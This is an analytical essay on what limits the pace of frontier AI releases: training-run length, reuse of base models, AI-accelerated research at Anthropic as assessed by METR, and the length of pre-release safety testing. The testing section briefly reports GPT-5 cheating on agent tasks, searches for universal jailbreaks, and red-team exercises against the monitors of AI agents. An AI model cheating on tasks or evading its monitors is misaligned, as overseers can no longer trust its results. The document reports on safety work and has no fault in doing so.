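The argument can still hold as an upper bound, even if developers don't use the formula. Sevilla and colleagues point out that many developers start runs at different times, so the largest model in any given quarter will tend to come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length. A developer that trains for two years risks being overtaken by a rival that started a year later. For runs shorter than the bound, commercial considerations probably matter more. A developer can see how much the model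 is still improving and compare that with what it would lose by reaching the market later. Epoch also expects competition between products to keep runs shorter than the theoretical limit.

A typical frontier training run in December 2026 would last about seven and a half months, working back from Epoch's crossover date at growth of 1.4x a year. This estimate is extrapolated from models with known training times, which probably include few of the leading developers' recent models. But even a run half that long would exceed the average gap between OpenAI's main releases, which is 65 to 78 days. Either runs have become much shorter than the trend suggests, or not every release needs its own run.

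### Releases that reuse a base model

GPT-5 is the best-documented case of a release date limiting the size of a training run. Each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips described above would take 289 days to perform them.

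Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates very roughly that they let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. On an unchanged cluster, this would shorten a 90-day pretraining run to 9 days.

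OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time. Post-training a bigger model takes more experiments, and each one takes longer and uses more chips. People also have to design and collect high-quality training tasks. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, so OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August 2025. This explanation is Epoch's reconstruction rather than OpenAI's account, and it covers only the final training. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the experiments probably used more compute than the smaller final run saved.

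Perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that several later releases also owed little to new pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports log-perplexity on a collection of the company's own code. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, or typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. The base model behind OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 scored about 0.76, or 47%.

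On the same chart, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Scores begin to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Equal scores don't prove that two models share a base, because a newer, smaller base from a new training run could match an old one at a fraction of the cost. The measurement may also be off, since OpenAI changed the program that divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worried that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Zvi thinks this is possible but unlikely.

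The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* supports the same general picture but gives a different date for the change. If its headline is right, OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 without fully retraining a base model after GPT-4.5. Those five releases spanned 210 days, with an average gap of 52 days. The lack of retraining doesn't fit well with an improvement beginning at GPT-5.3, unless OpenAI got that improvement by continuing to train an older base on new data.

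Outsiders can also look for shared bases by testing what a model knows. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, gave models eight-option multiple-choice questions about events on particular days. A model's answers get worse for events after its training data ends, and Shankar took the midpoint of the decline as the end of the data. For GPT-5.4, the estimate agreed with the date OpenAI had published.

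As of August 2026, the training data for all of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards appeared to end around late December 2025. Shankar inferred that the models came from a single pretraining run. Anthropic gave Opus 5's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, but its answers seemed to reflect no newer information than the other models' did, even about new versions of software packages. If Shankar is right, Anthropic released both Fable 5 and Opus 5 without a new pretraining run, and much of its faster pace of releases in 2026 came from reusing one.

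Shankar calls this speculation, and a shared cutoff doesn't establish a shared run, because two runs could use the same data. If Fable and the cheaper Opus differ in size, they can't be the same network, but one could be a distilled version of the other, a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one. According to Shankar, developers often distil one post-trained model into a family, which gives them several products from one expensive run. They may also release a version of a base model that is still training, as soon as it beats the previous finished model. A single run could then supply one release before it ends and several more afterwards.

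Some releases need no further training. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses more computing in parallel on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro held the ECI record until Fable 5 took it, so a release can set a record without further training.

### Runs that overlap

A developer that wants a new base model for every release can make the gaps between releases shorter than its training runs by starting each run before the previous one finishes. OpenAI seems to have come close to this in 2026.

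OpenAI's chief executive told staff by late March that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, which cites The Information. He expected a very strong model "in a few weeks". OpenAI published *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) about a month later. If GPT-5.5 was Spud, everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning, took about a month. This is a rare hint at an upper limit on the length of a leading developer's reinforcement learning runs, which these companies don't publish. The limit is plausible given that Olmo's final runs took 5 and 21 days. Post-training teams can also develop their methods on the previous base model while the new one is still training, so that much of their work is done by the time it is ready.

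GPT-5.6, released in July, seems to have had yet another base. Shankar found a distinct knowledge cutoff and estimated that its pretraining ended around late February. That would be a month before OpenAI reportedly finished Spud, even though GPT-5.6 came out 77 days after GPT-5.5. Either the two runs overlapped, or the data for GPT-5.6 stopped well before its training did. In the second case, the assumption that Shankar names as the weak point of the method would be wrong.

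GPT-6 Astra followed a little under two months after GPT-5.6, and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* called it an entirely new model. Eight days before its release, iXBT's Russian-language article *OpenAI завершила предтренировку модели Bel с более чем 10 трлн параметров* (2026) reported an anonymous leaker's claim that OpenAI had already finished pretraining the next base model. The leaker said that GPT-6's base was codenamed Doug and that its successor, Bel, had more than 10 trillion parameters. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but its perplexity chart includes an unreleased internal model with a better score than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose launch IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* dates to 17 November. So at least one stronger base existed before the public could use anything built on it.

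If Spud, the GPT-5.6 base, Doug and Bel were all separate full runs, OpenAI finished a new base about every two months between late February and late August. Two-month runs done one after another would produce that pattern, and so would six-month runs with three under way at any time. The leaks and estimates don't show which happened. In either case, a finished base waiting for release suggests that a later stage is causing the delay, which could be post-training, safety work or getting enough chips to serve such a large model. More pretraining capacity would only have added to the number of bases waiting.

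Overlap doesn't produce extra computing power, however. Suppose a developer can complete a run in three months on its whole cluster. If it splits the cluster in two, it can train two models side by side, but each takes six months. It finishes four models a year either way. Overlap helps when a new data centre opens while an old run is still going, or when one run can't use all the chips efficiently. Developers sometimes do the reverse and combine sites for a single large run, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Over a year, the number of new bases is

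number of bases = compute available for pretraining ÷ compute per base

and the developer decides how large each base should be.

### What would make training the limit again

Reusing a base model works only while post-training yields large improvements with little compute. In 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute, two such increases make the two stages equal after eight months. From then on, each tripling of post-training takes about as much compute as tripling a whole pretraining run used to, and another version of the same base would occupy the cluster for as long as a new base. Epoch doubted that the growth rates at the time could last much more than a year.

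Extra chips may also shorten reinforcement learning less than pretraining, because the model has to attempt a task before it can be updated on the result. If each attempt takes four hours and the run needs 500 rounds of attempts and updates, one after another, the run will take 83 days on any number of chips. Developers can overlap rounds to some extent, but training on longer tasks makes each round take longer.

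If developers return to training a large new base model for every release, the growth of their clusters will determine how often they can release. Epoch estimates that the computing power behind individual frontier runs grows about 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.3-fold growth of the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Another fit in the same analysis gives 3.2-fold, with an interval of 2.3 to 4.3. If a developer's computing power grows 2.3-fold a year and the compute it uses per base model keeps growing 4.8-fold, as in the past, it can train only 48% as many base models each year as the year before. A developer that trained four in one year could train about two in the next and one in the year after.

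Longer runs have so far helped to make up this difference for individual models, but they could no longer do so once they reached a ceiling of 8.6 months. A single cluster would then complete at most 1.4 runs a year, and base models could grow only as fast as the computing power of the clusters training them. The developer could build clusters faster or take a larger share of the world's chips, but its share can't grow forever. If chip supply or electricity then slowed the growth of clusters, training would again limit how often a developer could release a substantially larger base model.

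A developer could avoid this by scaling up its base models more slowly. If it repeats a six-month run a year later on a cluster with 2.4 times the computing power, the run takes two and a half months. If algorithms also improve 3x, it can match the old model in under a month. Faster algorithmic progress also shortens the best length of a run, which falls from 8.6 months to 4.6 if algorithms improve 10x a year instead of 3x and hardware improves as before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

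Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next base model from November to January to allow more work on security and alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Until that base model is ready, any new Claude model will have to come from an existing Anthropic base model or a smaller training run.

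## How far AI help with research removes the limits

Developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If a new model makes the researchers faster, they should finish the next model sooner, and that model should speed them up again. The extreme version is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the figure depends partly on the systems being measured. Also in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take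 a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Automating a share of the research work doesn't necessarily speed up releases by the same proportion. If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks but researchers still wait for the same experiments to finish, the next model may arrive hardly any sooner.

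### Why faster research might not bring faster progress

Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms, and each further doubling takes h times as much work as the last. Suppose also that each doubling makes the researchers s times as productive, because they now have a better model to help them. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × h ÷ s

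If h is 1.5 and AI gives no help, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months. If s is 1.2, they take 12, 15 and 19 months, so AI helps but progress still slows. If s is 2, they take 12, 9 and 7 months. The loop sustains itself only if s is larger than h. Otherwise the developer has to keep adding researchers or chips to maintain its pace.

Experiments also need computing power, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers' work and experiment compute. If compute stays fixed, an AI model that makes researchers four times as productive only doubles output, and one that makes them a hundred times as productive raises it tenfold. The limit is stricter if every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, because once the chips are fully occupied, faster researchers only add to the ideas waiting to be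 tested. AI agents also need chips to run. But AI can help researchers write more efficient code and stop unpromising trials early, which lets them run more experiments on the same chips.

Finally, most discoveries are of little use until a developer builds them into a trained model. Pretraining a new base model can take months, however quickly researchers produce ideas, although developers can add many improvements to an existing base model through post-training.

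Before METR saw Anthropic's data, it thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute meant that other inputs would have to grow a great deal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### METR's study of Anthropic

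METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

The team held about 15 interviews. It also studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. In a small number of cases, according to METR, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

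METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They based this range on all the evidence they saw, including some they couldn't publish, while the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty in one fit.

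METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. If a developer's compute grows fivefold every year, it still adds to progress, but that steady growth can't explain why progress sped up.

The finding implies a large change in everything other than compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines progress in compute and algorithms into one measure, effective compute. Its growth between two models is how many times as much compute the developer would have needed to match the newer model with the algorithms available when it made the older one, given about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

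Epoch AI estimates that the industry's training compute grows 4.8-fold a year and its algorithms improve about 3-fold, so effective compute grows about 14-fold. If scores on the index rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, algorithms would have to improve about 33-fold a year for scores to rise 1.9 times as fast with no change in the growth of training compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is 3.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's own rates may differ from the industry's, but the calculation shows why METR expected a smaller effect. Either Anthropic's methods began to improve several times faster than before, or the index exaggerates the change.

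### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It calls the number very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Eighty percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72. Without that contribution, Anthropic's models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period, so the additional help from AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6. That is a large effect given that, as Anthropic's staff told METR, research sped up mainly because AI assisted people and not because it worked fully autonomously. METR did see some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

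The staff's own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's Spanish-language *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

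The polls could be accurate without contradicting the company-wide estimate. By Amdahl's law, speeding up about 41% of the work 12-fold and leaving the rest unchanged makes the whole 1.6 times as fast. But there is little reason to trust the 12-fold figure. In a survey of AI users published in May, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. METR asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced, since someone can finish tasks much faster and still gain little if the extra tasks matter less.

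The amount of code employees produce is easier to measure but no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that under several standard economic models, this increase would mean that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output.

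In a simplified version of the calculation, code has a weight of one third in determining research output, and everything else has a weight of two thirds. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If code had a weight of one half, output would be multiplied by 2.8. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of them, which seems generous. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. If experiment compute matters as much as researchers' work, doubling that work multiplies total research output by only about 1.4.

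### Bottlenecks over the next twelve months

METR looked for limits in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It says it isn't confident in this assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

The finding is also narrower than it may sound, because it concerns only shortages that would stop progress. Even without such a shortage, some stage always limits the pace. Anthropic's researchers might well move faster with twice as many chips for experiments, even though they have enough to continue. The list also leaves out safety testing and the capacity to serve users, which can delay a release without slowing research.

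Outsiders can't check the reasoning because, as Zvi notes, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

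Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still considering the question, and he promised a separate report with the company's analysis in the coming weeks.

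His argument has some merit for descriptions of which methods had sped up research, because they would help rivals, and a faster race would leave less time for safety work. It is weaker for aggregate results, such as whether experiment compute is scarce, which would help rivals less and would let outsiders judge METR's forecast. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text was of each kind.

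Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a reason to look fast. But its own published estimates were lower than METR's, so it doesn't seem to have used the study to inflate its reputation.

### Models 2, 3 and 4

Some of METR's newest data came from the three unreleased models that Anthropic finished between July and October. METR calls them Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October), which are not Anthropic's internal names. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report describes a Model 2, presumably the same one, as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The August report also mentions a Model 1, which was broadly similar to the existing Mythos models and which Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely even inside the company.

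Anthropic finished three models in about four months despite the need to retrain. If the three share a base model, this is weak evidence of how quickly the company could train new base models, but it shows that staff can get a better assistant without waiting for a new generation.

The three models also help to explain how Anthropic can accelerate internally while public models stay close to their long-run trend of about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. Suppose a developer's internal models improve s times as fast as before, but its public models continue at the old rate. If the two start level, then after m months the public models will be

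m × (1 − 1/s)

months behind the internal ones. With s at 1.9, the lag after a year is 5.7 months. At 15 points a year for the public models, it is also a difference of 13.5 points, more than the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

This can continue only if the lag keeps growing. If a developer always released its models three months after finishing them, the public record would show the same acceleration three months late. Model 2 was still unreleased on 5 November, at least three months after its training ended, so the lag at Anthropic was long enough to hide some recent progress. The lag may have shrunk soon afterwards, since Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and could be a version of one of the three models.

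However, unreleased models explain only part of the difference. Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card published with Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Those models therefore raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9, which leaves most of the acceleration unexplained.

Some of the acceleration may come from comparing one company with the whole industry. The public trend follows the best model from any developer. If the frontier advances 14 points in a year and a developer that started 8 points behind catches up, that developer has gained 22 points, 1.6 times as many. METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low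 or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The choice of base period may also matter. METR lists an unusually low growth rate at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. About six of the 19 months in METR's base period came before the first reasoning models, which, according to Epoch AI, drove the industry's acceleration in 2024. Including slower months in the base period makes the following year look more exceptional.

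A single strong model can also look like a change in trend. In spring 2026, Anthropic fitted a line through its best models up to Opus 4.6 and found growth of about 13.6 points a year on its own index. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress, while the later Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score didn't show that the frontier had slowed again, but it also gave no sign that Mythos had sped up all of Anthropic's work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered an acceleration driven by Anthropic possible but thought it was too early to tell.

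Zvi agrees that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They do make it less likely, since several more models have continued the steeper line. But they are few, and they all come from one company, which could have made several improvements in the same year for reasons unrelated to AI assistance.

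METR also warns that the index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to verify. Anthropic could therefore double its rate of progress on well-specified problems without doing so on vague or open-ended work, and a large part of research is open-ended. METR says the error could also go the other way, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

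### Lower estimates from Anthropic and from outside

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true speedup could plausibly be more than twofold.

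METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also published a review of the August document on the same day as its main assessment, and concluded there that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

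Anthropic's and METR's figures conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic compared its research with the same research without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its pace in an earlier period. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration METR reported, AI's added contribution is a factor of about 1.6, which is also below two. Researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI would give a somewhat higher figure.

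Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, published in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, which is also consistent with 1.9. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it, based on her reading of the policy and the assessment.

Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) is more sceptical about OpenAI. Naam read the company's results on research tasks from its own work as flat, even as its models' benchmark scores kept rising. This matches METR's warning about well-specified tasks. A model can get much better at problems with checkable answers while giving researchers little more help with the rest of their work. Naam's evidence is about OpenAI and predates METR's study, so it can't refute a speed-up at Anthropic, but it makes it risky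 to assume that every developer has had one.

Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were still too weak to sustain themselves. In the earlier formula, this means that s is still below h, so each improvement in the models adds less to research speed than the next improvement requires. METR's result is compatible with this, because a large increase in AI use can nearly double the pace once without making every later generation arrive sooner than the last. To show a self-sustaining loop, METR would need to find that the pace was still rising after accounting for growth in researchers, chips and spending on AI agents. One year of faster progress, during which those inputs may also have grown, can't show that.

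More autonomous research would raise s, because people would hold up less of the work. Zvi cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. It rests on only a few months of data, and the later tasks are likely to be harder to hand over. McCandlish, summarising METR's findings, wrote that AI still couldn't make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Even if it could, Anthropic would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for models to train.

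## How long evaluation takes and when it holds a release back

Testing a finished model before release has taken from a few days to six months. Much of the difference comes from which kinds of test a developer chooses. Some tests finish sooner when run on more machines, while others depend on scarce experts, laboratory work or another organisation's staff. METR's search for bottlenecks at Anthropic did not cover this pre-release testing.

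### What fixes the length of a test

A set of tests can't finish faster than the larger of two numbers:

total testing time ÷ number of tests running at once

time of the longest single test

Suppose a developer has 1,000 tests that take an hour each and one that takes 40 hours. Ten machines need at least 104 hours to run them all. A hundred machines would need about 10 hours if the work divided evenly, but the long test still takes 40, so even a thousand machines would be no faster than that.

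Automated benchmarks benefit most from extra machines. They consist of many separate questions whose answers a program can check, so copies of the model can work on all of them at once. Automated attacks on a model scale in the same way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get a model past its safeguards on many subjects. A single A100 would have needed about 80 years, while 10,000 of them could finish in about three days. Repairs are slower because engineers can't fix a weakness until the search finds it, and they can't retest until they have fixed it.

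Benchmarks are only part of how AI labs test for the most serious dangers. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* puts their share at around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Another method is to have specialists probe the model, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. A panel of experts used a version that answers even harmful requests, worked through their own biological scenarios from beginning to end, and rated how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert. Ten experts can try ten scenarios at once, but they can't finish one scenario in a tenth of the time, because each question depends on the previous answer and few people know enough to judge the answers.

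In long agent tasks, a model works alone for hours with tools such as a code editor. Many attempts can run at once, but here too each action within an attempt has to wait for the result of the previous one. Some attempts also involve waiting for a small model to train. Afterwards, somebody has to check whether the model solved the task or cheated, though AI can do part of the checking. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

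Trials with human participants take the longest. A randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory ran from June to August 2025. Participants with AI help did not complete the full series of laboratory tasks significantly more often than those without it. The participants could work in parallel, but each needed weeks in the laboratory, and more computing power could not speed up cell growth. The investigators published their results in February 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Google had released Gemini 3, so newer models had already replaced the ones tested.

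Such a trial can still be useful if it shows how well cheaper tests predict what people can actually do, because developers could then use those tests on later models. But developers can't use the trial to clear a particular model for release unless they are willing to wait months.

Outside reviewers add other delays. They need a contract, access and something to examine, and the developer often checks their text before publication. For gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its risk experiments because repeating them would have taken too many resources. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the experiments. Several reviewers can read the same material in parallel, but only after the developer has produced it.

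### Six months for GPT-4 and days for o3

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had drastically shortened its safety testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). According to Windows Central's account of the report, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one person said they discovered dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week. OpenAI released o3 five days after the report.

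The sources also complained that the testing had become less thorough. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by training models further on relevant material to see how dangerous they could become. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had run such tests only on older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the versions it later released.

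OpenAI replied that those checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that machines can run, as the later search for jailbreaks shows. It is less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought to look for. Suppose testers have the same chance of discovering a dangerous ability on every day of testing, and need 60 days on average. The probability of finding it within t days is

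1 − e^(−t/60)

Testers would then catch the danger 95% of the time in a 180-day window and 11% of the time in a 7-day window. To reach 95% in a week, they would have to search about 26 times as fast. The 60-day figure is only an illustration, since the GPT-4 discovery is a single case. The testers of o3 also knew better where to look than the testers of GPT-4 did, because they had learned from two years of work on similar models.

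### Testing windows since then

Outside testers have reported longer access windows for later models than for o3, but still a matter of weeks. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days, tested the model on five tasks and described its evaluation as preliminary. The two figures are for different developers and come from different studies, so they don't establish a trend, but both fall within the range that miclchen found in public records.

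Deeper examinations take longer. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises from 2026 in which one or two people spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's study of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express, and Anthropic finished training at least one new model in that time.

Written reviews can arrive later still. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that both the report and the review applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR's reviews of the August report followed on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Reviews this late can improve the next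 risk report, but they can't hold back models released in the meantime.

Developers can shorten testing by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks, and that it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic makes a similar comparison for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it judged no more capable than its most advanced models.

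This suits frequent releases in small steps, since a small step gives testers less to find. But small steps add up. If each of ten models is 2 points better on the ECI than the one before, the last is 18 points above the first, even though testers comparing each model with the previous one saw only a modest change. A developer can guard against this by repeating the full set of tests each time capability rises by a fixed amount, whatever the size of each release.

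### Why tests get harder to build

Safety tests saturate as other benchmarks do. OpenAI introduced a harder set of conversations for its checks on forbidden content because models were scoring close to the maximum on the old one. It also thinks HealthBench, its test of medical answers released little more than a year earlier, is approaching the point where noise hides further improvement.

METR ran into a similar problem with its time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its existing suite because only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. If a model solves three of five tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. With 30 successes in 50 tasks, the interval narrows to between 45% and 74%.

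Adding long tasks takes more work than adding short ones, because someone has to time skilled people doing them. The length of task that models can handle has doubled about every four months. To keep the same number of tasks at the frontier, METR would need eight times as many hours of human work after a year. One person's attempt at a task would grow from 16 hours to 128, or more than three working weeks. METR can collect these times in advance and reuse them for every model, so they needn't delay a particular release if METR starts early enough to have the tests ready before the model is.

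Even the existing comparison times are uncertain. Some are based on a few attempts, and METR had to estimate the times for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measure is therefore better for tracking a trend than for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, which is what a release decision usually requires.

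The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

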